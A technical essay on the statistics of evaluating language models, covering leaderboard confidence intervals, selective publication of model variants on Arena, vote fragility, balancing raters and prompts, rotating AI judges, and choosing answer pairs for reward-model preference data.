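The interval in the last row is 55% wider than the usual one, and matching the usual width would take 2.4 times as many votes. Planning ten looks in advance takes fewer extra votes and suits an organiser who updates a leaderboard on fixed dates.

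Rankings need more protection because they combine many comparisons. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked the results 200 times. Ordinary rank intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs. Their method controls the error at every look. At a planned halfway look, it confirmed about as many differences as the strongest method designed for a single look.

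That method applies to benchmarks on which every model answers the same questions, not to battles. For battles with adaptively chosen pairs, Khosravi and Huo point to a 2026 method by Gu and colleagues, which divides the permitted error equally among all ordered pairs of models. With 50 models there are 2,450 ordered pairs, so the gambler's target for each pair rises from 20 dollars to 49,000. Because her wealth grows exponentially when A really is better, she needs only about 3.6 times as many votes to reach the higher target.

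### When the developer chooses what to publish

Even a fixed plan with a fixed stopping time gives misleading scores if a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best result. Singh and colleagues found that Arena allowed this. They identified 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in the period leading up to the Llama 4 release, and 43 counting the vision leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic labs had none. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed.

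The two sides also disagreed about how much the practice raises scores. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200 and recorded the best estimated score. They report a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants in their text, but about 100 points for only ten in their summary of findings. These figures are inconsistent, since they imply standard deviations of about 27 and 65 points in the variants' scores. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary variance, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

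Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a distortion. If the variants differ in quality, a developer who picks the best one gets a better model, and Arena considers this a benefit of testing. Suppose 20 variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 3,000 votes. The best observed score is then about 39 points above the family's average, of which about 36 points are real and about 4 are luck.

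If the variants are identical, their scores differ only by luck. The table gives the average error of the best score in that case, in Elo points, calculated by assuming that errors are independent and opponents are equally strong.

| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Arena's figure of 11 points is therefore about right for 50 variants and 3,000 votes. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require real differences between the variants or far fewer votes. But 11 points is still more than the 7-point gap between the top two models on Arena's list of November 22, 2026. The published interval does not account for the selection either. With 27 identical variants, the 95% interval of the highest-scoring one lies entirely above the true score half the time, compared with 2.5% for a single variant.

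Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the intervals overlapped and that the difference was statistical noise. A developer exploits this kind of noise by publishing the better score. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, so part of that gap was probably real.

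Fresh votes remove the effect if the site discards the votes from the test. If it keeps them, fresh votes only reduce the error. After 3,000 test votes and 2,000 fresh ones, 60% of the original error remains, and cutting it to a tenth takes 27,000 fresh votes. In May 2025, LMArena began to mark scores as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes arrived, but only if more than ten models had been tested in parallel. That threshold was too high, since the best of ten variants already gains two thirds as much from luck as the best of 50. Under its 2026 policy, Arena marks the score of any previously tested model as preliminary until it has "enough" fresh votes, but gives no number. Neither policy specifies whether the test votes stay in the score.

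A developer can gain from luck without any private testing by releasing several near-identical models. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that, under broad conditions, an extra copy of a competitive model raises its developer's chance of ranking first. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of ranking first. If one of them enters ten copies instead, its chance rises to 53%.

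In simulations based on Arena's scores of January 1, 2026, some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. The gains were larger on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair, and for models with tightly clustered scores. The simulations ranked models by score alone, without ties. Readers who look at Arena's rank spreads would be less easily misled, because the copies and their close rivals would have overlapping ranks.

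Hays and colleagues suggest that each developer rank its own models in advance. If a model scores higher than any model its developer ranked above it, the site lowers its score to the lowest score among those higher-ranked models. If a developer submits two identical copies, its best adjusted score is always that of the copy it ranked first, so the second copy gives it no extra chance at a high score. A developer that ranks its models wrongly can lower a good model's score, but a variant avoids much of this by adjusting scores only when the confidence intervals overlap. Hays and colleagues agree with Arena that developers cannot use private testing to benefit from noise if the public score uses only fresh votes.

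### When a few votes decide the order

Correct error bars describe how much scores would vary if the site collected a new set of votes, but not whether a few votes determine the present ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the leader. Checking every possible set is infeasible, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores. Refitting confirmed the changes they report, but a smaller set might exist.

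Removing two votes from a dataset of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. Both votes were losses to much lower-ranked models, one in 43rd place and the other in 45th. Such upsets have the most influence because a loss that the model had a 5% chance of suffering moves its score almost twice as far as a loss in an even match. Oyarhoseini and colleagues, using a slightly different search on the same data, had to remove five votes or reverse three to change the leader. In MT-Bench, a set of 3,355 human votes on six models, both teams had to remove 92 votes to change the leader.

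Removing two of the 57,477 votes changed the leader mostly because the top two models were practically tied. If a model has 1,800 votes, removing two upset losses raises its score by about one Elo point, far less than its standard error. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Arena votes, the leader stayed the same in 77% of trials. With ranks based on confidence intervals, 29 votes had to be removed to change the group in first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the lower model had to end up clearly ahead, and needed 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets.

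This comparison cannot show that a better allocation of votes made MT-Bench more stable. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert raters and 80 carefully written questions may explain the difference. MT-Bench also has six models instead of Arena's 64, and therefore about 224 votes per pair instead of 29. Its top two models, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, came from different companies, while Arena's top two were successive versions of the same model.

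The percentages also depend on dataset size. With only two models and $N$ votes, removing $2\sqrt{N}$ of the leader's wins erases a lead of two standard errors. That is 3.5% of 3,355 votes but only 0.8% of 57,477, so the larger dataset looks more fragile even though the evidence for the leader is equally strong.

Isolating the effect of balance would require one large pool of votes, with the same models, raters and kinds of prompt throughout. A researcher could draw many balanced and unbalanced samples of equal size from this pool and count how many votes must be removed from each to change the leader. Balance would not help much if the top two models were as close as Arena's top two, because no allocation of a few thousand votes can reliably separate models that are one point apart.

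## Prompts and raters as blocks

The variance formulas so far treat the votes on a pair as independent, but in practice one rater casts many votes, and one prompt may be used in many comparisons. Agricultural statisticians grouped plots into blocks so that differences in soil would cancel. Similarly, because the same person reads both answers to the same prompt, each vote cancels some, but not all, of the differences between prompts and between raters.

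### What a comparison cancels

Suppose that rater $u$ reads model $i$'s answer to prompt $q$ and perceives its quality as

$$Y_{iqu} = s_i + b_q + c_u + g_{iq} + h_{iu} + \varepsilon_{iqu}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's score, $b_q$ is how easy the prompt is, and $c_u$ is how generous the rater is. The model may be unusually strong or weak on this prompt, which is $g_{iq}$, and the rater may like or dislike the model's style, which is $h_{iu}$. The last term is noise. The rater votes for whichever answer seems better, so the vote depends on the difference:

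$$Y_{iqu}-Y_{jqu} = (s_i-s_j)+(g_{iq}-g_{jq})+(h_{iu}-h_{ju})+\text{noise}.$$

The prompt's difficulty and the rater's strictness cancel, but the other two terms, called interactions, remain. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, illustrates the difference with a survey of 303 students in Vienna who chose between foreign universities. A student's age would cancel if it affected all the universities equally, but knowledge of Spanish does not cancel, because it made students more likely to choose Barcelona.

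### Why more votes from the same raters don't help

Suppose that $R$ raters and $Q$ prompts are each spread evenly over all the pairs. If $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the raters' tastes and $\sigma_g$ that of the models' special strengths, the difference between two models of similar strength has a variance of about

$$\frac{2\sigma_h^2}{R}+\frac{2\sigma_g^2}{Q}+\frac{4(v-1)}{N}.$$

More votes shrink only the last term. Indirect evidence doesn't shrink the other two either, because a rater's tastes add up along a chain of models just as the scores do.

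The table shows the standard errors for 20 models if tastes have a standard deviation of 50 Elo points, leaving prompts aside.

| Raters | Votes per rater | Total votes | Error from taste | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,900 | 19,000 | 22 | 25 |
| 10 | 19,000 | 190,000 | 22 | 23 |
| 100 | 190 | 19,000 | 7 | 13 |

The usual formula gives 11 points for the first row, so it understates the variance by a factor of five. Collecting ten times as many votes from the same people barely reduces the error, while recruiting ten times as many people nearly halves it without requiring more votes. Differences in taste between raters count as error only if the organiser wants to know what people in general prefer. A publisher choosing a model for its own ten editors can ignore this source of error.

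In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three Bangla speakers rate eight AI models' emoji summaries of 290 sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters' averages were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, but these differences in strictness cancel when the models are compared, because every rater scored every model. The raters also differed in taste, and those differences did not cancel. One rater gave about 0.33 points more for each extra emoji, while another was almost indifferent to length.

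A test that ignored the raters' tastes found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three raters as a sample from a larger population, none of the 28 differences was significant, and leaving out one rater changed the winner in two of the three cases. They calculated that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters, and that three would not be enough however many sentences they rated. Even 27 is probably too few, because the calculation treats the observed spread between the models as real, and that spread was no larger than the raters' disagreements alone would produce. But with only three raters, the study can't show that the models are equally good.

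An organiser can get more honest error bars by treating each rater's votes as a cluster. The middle matrix of the sandwich formula then becomes

$$M=\sum_u m_u m_u^\top,\qquad m_u=\sum_{t\text{ by }u} w_t\,(H_t-\hat p_t)\,x_t.$$

If a rater's votes keep differing from the fitted values in the same direction, those differences now add up before the formula squares them. A bootstrap that resamples whole raters instead of single votes has the same effect. Both methods need dozens of raters to work well.

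### Balancing raters, prompts and sides

Giving every pair the same number of votes does not control these errors by itself. Suppose 95 raters each take two of the 190 pairs, chosen so that the two pairs share no model, and vote 100 times on each. Every pair gets 100 votes, so the design is balanced in the classical sense, but each pair's result depends on one person's taste. The error from taste is 22 points, compared with 7 if the same 95 people spread their votes over all the pairs.

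If one rater compares models A and B and another compares B and C, the estimated difference between A and C includes both raters' tastes for B. If one rater judges both pairs, that rater's taste for B cancels out. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk therefore advise against giving observers different sets of pairs unless the analysis accounts for the observers.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) reached a similar conclusion for machine translation, using scores instead of votes. It found that comparisons between systems become more accurate when the systems translate the same sentences and, where possible, the same raters judge the translations.

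*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) applies this by giving each translation to the same three annotators under all three rating methods it compares. The setup comes from *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024).

A paid study can therefore give each rater an even spread of pairs and each pair an even spread of prompts and screen positions. Here is a schedule for three models, six raters and three prompts. Each pair lists the model on the left of the screen first.

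| Rater | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–B | B–C | C–A |
| 2 | B–C | C–A | A–B |
| 3 | C–A | A–B | B–C |
| 4 | B–A | C–B | A–C |
| 5 | C–B | A–C | B–A |
| 6 | A–C | B–A | C–B |

Each rater judges every pair once and sees every prompt once. Each pair meets every prompt twice, once in each order. Each rater also sees every model once on the left and once on the right, so a preference for the left cancels within that rater's votes. Let $\delta$ be the advantage of the left side and $d_{AC}$ the lead of A over C in rater 1's eyes. The balanced estimate counts the direct comparison twice and the chain through B once:

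$$\frac{2(d_{AC}-\delta)+(d_{AB}+\delta)+(d_{BC}+\delta)}{3}=d_{AC}.$$

The cancellation is exact for measurements and approximate for votes.

Twenty models form 190 pairs, so 100 raters who each judge every pair once use exactly the budget of 19,000 votes. The pairs are numbered from 1 to 190 and the prompts from 1 to 100. Rater $r$ judges pair $p$ on prompt $p+r$, starting again at 1 after prompt 100, so each pair is judged once on every prompt. Half of the raters see each pair in reverse order.

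If the 190 comparisons among 20 models are too many for one person, five raters can share them. With the models arranged in a ring, one rater compares each model with those one and two places further on, the next rater uses distances of three and four, and so on up to nine and ten. Each rater judges at most 40 pairs. Within each rater's share, every model appears equally often, and the comparisons connect all the models, directly or indirectly. These are the statistician Maurice Kendall's two minimum requirements, which David uses as a starting point in *The Structure of Cyclic Paired-Comparison Designs*.

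Reusing 100 prompts makes sense only if prompts are expensive. If models' special strengths also have a standard deviation of 50 points, 100 prompts contribute an error of 7 points, while 19,000 prompts used once each would contribute about 2. With single-use prompts, the organiser can balance kinds of prompt, such as code and poetry, instead of individual prompts.

### When visitors choose the prompts

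An arena gets this variety of prompts for free. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a page on a public set of Arena votes, hardly any prompt recurs across pairs of models. Arena also has far more raters than a paid study, though some vote much more than others. If rater $u$ casts $m_u$ votes, the number of raters in the variance formula becomes roughly

$$R_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N^2}{\sum_u m_u^2}.$$

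*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 33,000 Arena votes from 13,000 internet addresses. Only 42 voters cast 50 or more votes, but together they cast 4,321, or 13% of the total. From these figures, the effective number of raters is at most about 2,100. That is still plenty, because if raters' tastes varied with a standard deviation of 50 points, they would add an error of only 1.5 points.

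More votes only make the scores a more precise average over Arena's visitors, who may differ from the people a company wants to serve. Arena cannot choose its voters, but since September 2025 it has filtered out users whose voting patterns look statistically anomalous.

Users can also influence which models receive which prompts. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where users submit a data-analysis task and choose one of the two models, and the platform adds the other. It hides the models' names until the vote and randomises which side each model appears on. But if users choose models that they expect to suit the task, those models receive more prompts on which they are unusually strong, and randomising the sides does not correct this.

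### Correcting a bias in the fit

Position is the easiest of these effects to measure. Suppose the left answer wins 55% of votes between equal models, an advantage of 35 Elo points. A model that always appeared on the left would gain all 35 points. If each pair appeared equally often in both orders, a true gap of 100 points would be estimated as 99, because the average of the two win rates is slightly closer to 50% than the true win rate. If the left answer won 70% of votes between equal models, the estimate would be 84.

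An organiser can remove this remaining error by adding a position term to the model, as Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver proposed in 1977. Bush, Street and Burgess, in *Optimal Designs for Stated Choice Experiments that Incorporate Position Effects*, prove that if the items are equally good and appear equally often in each position, the data give separate information about items and positions. Estimating the position term then does not make the scores less precise. They also quote the textbook view that balance alone is enough "unless the effects are large or are of interest in themselves". Kessels and Mee (2024) recommend both balance and an order term.

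Since May 2026, Arena has used terms of this kind in its text, vision, search and document leaderboards to correct the two biases in chats converted into battles, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same developer as the chat's earlier answers. Arena names the terms without giving the formula, but the natural form is

$$\text{log-odds that the left model wins}=s_L-s_R+\alpha D+\beta\,(O_L-O_R).$$

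$D$ is 1 for a converted chat and 0 for an ordinary battle. $O$ is 1 if the model's developer also made the model that wrote the earlier answers, and 0 otherwise.

Arena can randomise the sides, but it can't balance the earlier answers, because they come from a conversation already under way. Suppose the same-organisation advantage is 30 points and 40% of converted chats began with one developer's models. Without a correction, that developer's models would gain about 12 points in these battles over models from a developer whose models started none of the chats.

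A correction can replace balance only if the organiser has recorded what causes the bias and each model appears both with and without the advantage. If a model always followed its own developer's answers, no fit could separate the advantage from the model's score. The bias must also have the form that the correction assumes. A single $\beta$ would leave errors if the advantage were larger for some developers than for others.

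The advantage also may not be entirely a bias. Visitors who were already chatting with one developer's model may like its style. If so, part of the advantage is the taste term $h_{iu}$, and the correction removes that part too.

### Rotating AI judges

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, studied the assignment of raters for AI judges that score single answers. They model a score as the evaluated model's true ability plus effects for the question, the particular answer and the judge, plus a residual. For a fixed number of scores, they compare three plans:

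- Every judge scores every answer. The judges' biases cancel, but the budget covers fewer answers.
- One randomly chosen judge scores each answer. The budget covers more answers, but the biases cancel only on average.
- The judges take turns, one per answer. The biases cancel exactly and the budget covers just as many answers.

Let $K$ be the number of judges, and let $\sigma_\beta^2$, $\sigma_\gamma^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ be the variances for answers, judges and the residual. The variance per score is $K\sigma_\beta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ with the full panel, $\sigma_\beta^2+\sigma_\gamma^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ with random judges, and $\sigma_\beta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ when judges take turns. Taking turns therefore never gives a higher variance than either alternative.

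Zhu and colleagues tested this on the 80 questions of MT-Bench, with three models, ten answers per question and five judges. Their estimates give these variances per score, leaving out the choice of questions, which affects all three plans equally:

| Model evaluated | All five judges | Random judge | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.82 | 2.70 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.32 | 1.87 | 1.37 |
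| GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.64 |

Having judges take turns reduces the variance by 27% to 35% compared with choosing them at random. The judges differed in which models they favored as well as in strictness. One judge's bias could vary by about 1.7 points between models on the ten-point scale, and Qwen, which the other judges rated lowest, rated itself highest. Taking turns averages these biases over the panel but cannot remove a bias that the whole panel shares.

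Human raters can be rotated like AI judges, but their differences in taste don't cancel exactly. Five AI judges can be the entire panel of interest, whereas ten people are a sample, so a tenth of the variance in taste remains however evenly they share the work. Adjusting for strictness also brings no gain, because a vote between two answers already removes its effect. The advice to spend the budget on new answers still applies. A project like NVIDIA's, which collects three to five judgements per pair of answers, would rank models more precisely by spreading the same number of votes over more prompts, although repeated judgements help to identify careless raters.

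### Raters who differ in sharpness

Some raters notice small differences in quality and others vote almost at random. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each AI judge $k$ a sharpness $\gamma_k$ and set

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_k(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

A vote then provides $\gamma_k^2\,p(1-p)$ units of information about the difference in scores. When two models are evenly matched, a judge with sharpness 2 provides 16 times as much information per vote as one with sharpness 0.5. In simulations, the usual Bradley–Terry intervals contained the true scores less often as votes accumulated, because they narrowed around the wrong values. Intervals from the new model stayed close to their intended 95% coverage.

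In a balanced design, where every judge sees every pair equally often, ignoring differences in the judges' sharpness doesn't bias the ranking. A model with a higher score still has a higher average win rate, and a fit to balanced data ranks models by that rate. The estimated score gaps and the error bars can still be wrong. If sharp judges mostly see some pairs and dull judges mostly see others, the order can be wrong too.

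Liu, Li and colleagues had already applied the same formula to human voters on Arena, using only the 42 who had cast at least 50 votes. It improved predictions only slightly, raising the chance of ranking a random win above a random loss from 75.0% to 75.8%. One difficulty is that sharpness takes many votes to estimate. If the models in a typical pair are 100 points apart and a voter's true sharpness is 1, an estimate from 103 votes, the average for these voters, has a standard error of about 0.36. The method therefore suits paid raters with hundreds of votes each better than visitors who cast only a few.

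The formula also assumes that all raters agree on the order of the models and differ only in how accurately they judge it. The fit therefore can't distinguish a careful rater with unusual tastes from a careless one, and it gives both less weight. That may be acceptable for AI judges, but with people it would move the scores towards the majority's taste. An organiser who wants every rater to count equally should keep the votes unweighted and recruit more raters.

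## Preference data for training a reward model

A reward model scores answers instead of models, so it learns from whatever distinguishes the two answers in each vote. The choice of models matters only because different models write different kinds of answers. Comparing every pair of models equally often is therefore not optimal in general, even when all the models are equally strong.

### Information about features

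The simplest reward model is linear:

$$r(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y).$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ features of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\theta$ is the list of their weights. A feature can be something easy to interpret, such as the answer's length, but developers usually take the features from a language model with its last layer removed, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*.

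Write $z$ for the features of the first answer minus those of the second. The first answer then wins with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta^\top z})$. Any feature that both answers share cancels. The information matrix adds up the differences within the pairs:

$$M=\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)\,z_t z_t^\top.$$

For a new pair with feature difference $z$, the predicted reward gap has a variance of about $z^\top M^{-1}z$. This quantity is the counterpart of effective resistance on a leaderboard.

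Scoring models is the special case in which each model has its own feature, equal to 1 for answers that the model wrote and 0 for all others. Every $z$ then contains a 1, a −1 and zeros, and $M$ becomes the Laplacian. Zhu and colleagues point this out, as do Li and Xu (2026) in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*.

Zhu and colleagues extended the leaderboard bound of Shah and colleagues to arbitrary features. If the data cover every feature direction, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

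$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\bigl(z_t^\top(\hat\theta-\theta)\bigr)^2}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of votes, $C$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is a floor on $p(1-p)$ that follows from limits on the features and weights. The left side is the typical error of the predicted reward gap over the pairs that raters compared. Four times as many votes halve the bound, whichever pairs the organiser chose.

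The bound does not directly cover pairs that differ in other ways, and a reward model must score many such pairs. Training shifts a language model towards answers with high rewards, including those whose rewards are too high by mistake. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible answers in which always picking the answer with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 units of true reward on average, however many votes there are. In that case, subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each estimate makes the loss shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The margin is large for answers unlike those in the data, so the choice of pairs also determines which answers the language model can safely learn to write.

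### Four models and one feature

Suppose raters care about only one feature, whether an answer uses bulleted lists. Models A and B never use them and models C and D always do, so the four models have feature values of 0, 0, 1 and 1. Splitting 600 votes evenly gives each of the six pairs 100 votes.

The votes on A–B and C–D, a third of the total, have $z=0$ and contribute nothing to $M$, so they give no information about the weight of lists. If that weight is close to zero, each of the other 400 votes contributes 0.25, and the estimated weight has a standard error of 0.1, or 17 Elo points. Moving the uninformative votes to the other four pairs would reduce the standard error to 14 points. The even split needs 50% more votes to reach the same precision.

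If lists are the only thing that matters, all 600 votes could go to the A–C pair without any loss. On a leaderboard, this allocation would leave B and D without a score.

### The most informative pair is won 92% of the time

Many features vary by degree, so the organiser can also choose how far apart the two answers are. For one feature with weight $\theta$, a vote on a pair with difference $z$ gives

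$$p(1-p)\,z^2=\frac{u^2\,p(1-p)}{\theta^2}$$

units of information about the weight, where $u=\theta z$ is the reward gap. The weight is fixed, so the organiser should maximise $u^2p(1-p)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$u\tanh(u/2)=2,$$

which has the solution $u\approx2.40$. The better answer then wins about 92% of votes, and the gap is 417 Elo points.

| Reward gap in Elo points | Better answer wins | Information about the gap itself | Information about the weight, as a share of the maximum |
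|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0% |
| 100 | 64% | 0.230 | 17% |
| 200 | 76% | 0.183 | 55% |
| 417 | 92% | 0.076 | 100% |
| 600 | 97% | 0.030 | 81% |
| 800 | 99% | 0.010 | 47% |

The third column matters for a leaderboard, where close pairs give the most information per vote. For a feature weight, doubling the difference between the answers quadruples $z^2$, which outweighs the drop in $p(1-p)$ until the result is nearly certain. Two answers with the same value of the feature may split the votes evenly, but the feature doesn't affect that split.

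The organiser does not know the weight in advance and has to guess it to choose the 92% pair, so the choice is only locally optimal, like the designs for unequal models. A guess that is wrong by a factor of two in either direction still gives 42% to 58% of the maximum information. If no two answers differ enough to reach 92%, the best pair is the one with the largest difference.

Pairs this lopsided are risky in small samples. With 20 votes, there is an 18% chance that the better answer wins every time, which makes the estimated weight infinite. Li and Xu stress that an information matrix can look adequate without ruling out an infinite estimate. The calculation also assumes that reward rises in a straight line with the feature. If raters like longer answers up to a point and then dislike them, comparing only very short answers with very long ones would not reveal the turning point.

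With several features, an evenly matched pair can be highly informative. Suppose one answer is much more accurate, the other is much easier to read, and raters split 50–50 because these advantages cancel. The reward gap is zero, but $z$ is large, and the vote measures how raters trade accuracy against readability. Increasing both differences by the same factor keeps the pair even and gives more information about the tradeoff. The 92% rule applies to the overall strength of a preference, but tradeoffs are best measured with pairs that are close in reward and far apart in features.

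### When an even split over models is still optimal

Under the D-criterion, choosing pairs of AI models for a leaderboard is the same problem as choosing them for a reward model if two conditions hold. First, each AI model has a single feature vector that doesn't change with the prompt. Second, the differences between the $v$ AI models' vectors span $v-1$ dimensions, and the reward model has exactly $v-1$ weights to estimate.

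To see why, stack the feature vectors in a matrix $\Phi$ with one row per model. The scores are $\Phi\theta$, and the information about the weights is $M=\Phi^\top L\,\Phi$, where $L$ is the Laplacian for the scores. Under the two conditions, the weights and the score differences determine each other, so

$$\det M = c\times\text{the product of the nontrivial eigenvalues of } L,$$

where the constant $c$ depends on the features but not on the votes. The allocation that maximises one side also maximises the other. For equally strong models, that is the even split. The average variance of the weights is a different matter, because it depends on the features' units, and an even split need not minimise it.

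The models in the list example fail the second condition because their features span one dimension instead of three. Real models usually fail the first condition too, because the same model writes a long answer to one prompt and a short answer to the next.

This variation makes the choice of models matter less. Suppose the feature is length, A and B have an average of 0, C and D have an average of 1, and each model's answers vary around its average with a standard deviation of 1. The squared difference between two answers then averages 2 for A–B and C–D, and 3 for the other four pairs. Splitting comparisons evenly across all six pairs gives an average of 2.67. Compared with using only the four pairs that average 3, the even split loses 11% of the information about a small weight, whereas it would lose a third if each model's answers didn't vary.

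Choosing which answers to compare helps far more than choosing which models to compare. If one model writes eight answers to a prompt and their lengths are normally distributed, the squared difference between the longest and the shortest averages 8.8 times the variance in length, over four times the average for two random answers from that model.

### How preference sets choose answers

No well-known preference set follows an exact balanced design, but some come close by chance.

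For InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI released in 2022, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. According to Zhu and colleagues, the answers came from existing models, and the training procedure split each ranking into all its pairs. Each answer is therefore compared with every other answer to its prompt exactly once. The comparisons are completely balanced within each prompt, but no answer appears under two prompts, so only shared features connect the prompts.

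UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labeled by an AI judge, collects answers to each prompt from four models in a pool of 17. An exact BIBD for this setup would repeat every 68 prompts, with each pair of models appearing together three times per cycle. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the selection as uniformly random. Over about 60,000 prompts, each of the 136 pairs would appear together roughly 2,650 times on average, with counts typically within 2% of that, so the judged answers are balanced for practical purposes.

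The set of answers is balanced, but the pairs used for training are not, because the usual procedure takes the answer the judge scored highest and pairs it with a random one of the other three. If the ranking of the models were the same on every prompt, the strongest model would appear in 24% of the training pairs and the weakest in 8%, and two weak models would hardly ever be paired.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies which reward function a model learns from pairs selected in this way. It builds on a theory that learning from a limited set depends on how clear the preferences are and how well the comparisons connect the answers.

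PRISM, a dataset of human ratings, mixes two designs. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) explains that the first turn of each conversation draws its answers from a pool of 21 models, while all later answers come from the model that won the first turn. The first turns resemble an incomplete block design. Later turns compare answers from the same model, and models that raters like supply more of these comparisons. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 100, so training can also use how strongly they preferred one answer to another.

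Human-labelled sets described in 2025 papers differ just as much:

- An even split of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference would give each pair of its 17 models about 298 samples.
- Community Alignment has four answers per prompt, all from Llama 3.3 70B. Its creators sampled them so that they take different positions, and users picked the best. A balanced design over models has no meaning here, because there is only one model.
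- MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of answers to 5,323 prompts. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair. Repeated votes make the result for a pair more reliable, but they add no new feature differences.

### What a ranking is worth

A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs but contains less information than 36 separate votes. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, the result for A and C follows. A labeller who underrates one answer also distorts all eight pairs that include it.

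The ranking version of the Bradley–Terry model, known as Plackett–Luce, makes the loss easy to calculate. It assumes that the labeller picks the best answer first, then the best of the rest, and so on. For $K$ equally good answers, one ranking is worth

$$2\left(K-1-\tfrac12-\dots-\tfrac1K\right)$$

independent votes spread evenly over the pairs. If the trainer splits the ranking and fits the pairs as if they were separate votes, it is worth $3K(K-1)/(2(K+1))$.

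| Answers ranked | Pairs | Worth in independent votes, full ranking | Worth when split into pairs | Worth if the labeller picks only the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 |

Zhu and colleagues proved the general result that the middle columns illustrate. Both methods converge to the right weights, but using the full ranking gives estimates with smaller variance in large samples. In this example, splitting the ranking loses 6% of the information with four answers and 12% with nine.

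The larger danger is overconfidence, because error bars that treat the split pairs as independent understate the variance by a factor of $(K+1)/3$, which is 1.7 for four answers and 3.3 for nine. An organiser who compares designs by counting pairs would make the same mistake. Ranking can still be a good use of a labeller's time, since reading nine answers once is much less work than reading 12 pairs.

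### Designs fixed before the votes

Since $M$ depends on the features of the answers, an organiser can generate many answers, compute their features and choose which to show raters, all before collecting any votes. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues do this for rankings in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024). They treat the answers to each question as a list and maximise the determinant of the information matrix by choosing how often raters should rank each list. They replace the unknown factors $p(1-p)$ with a constant, which leaves only the feature differences.

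Mukherjee and colleagues proved that the resulting D-optimal design also minimises the largest prediction variance over all the lists. For $d$ features, it never needs more than $d(d+1)/2$ different lists, however many are available. They also explain that random choice fails when few questions involve a certain feature. If only one question in 400 involves it, random choice uses that question for one ranking in 400, while the optimal design repeats the question as often as needed to estimate the feature's effect.

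In their experiments, they counted how many rankings the design needed to match the best result of the closest rival methods.

| Data | Questions | Answers per question | Features | Rankings needed, optimal design | Rankings needed, closest rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 400 | 4 | 36 | 60 | 100 |
| Nectar | 2,000 | 5 | 100 | 150 | 500 |
| Anthropic | 2,000 | 2 | 36 | 300 | 1,000 |

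Uniform random choice was among the closest rivals on the synthetic and Anthropic data. The questions and answers in the last two rows are real, but the raters are simulated. They follow exactly the linear model that the design assumes, so the savings with human raters could be smaller.

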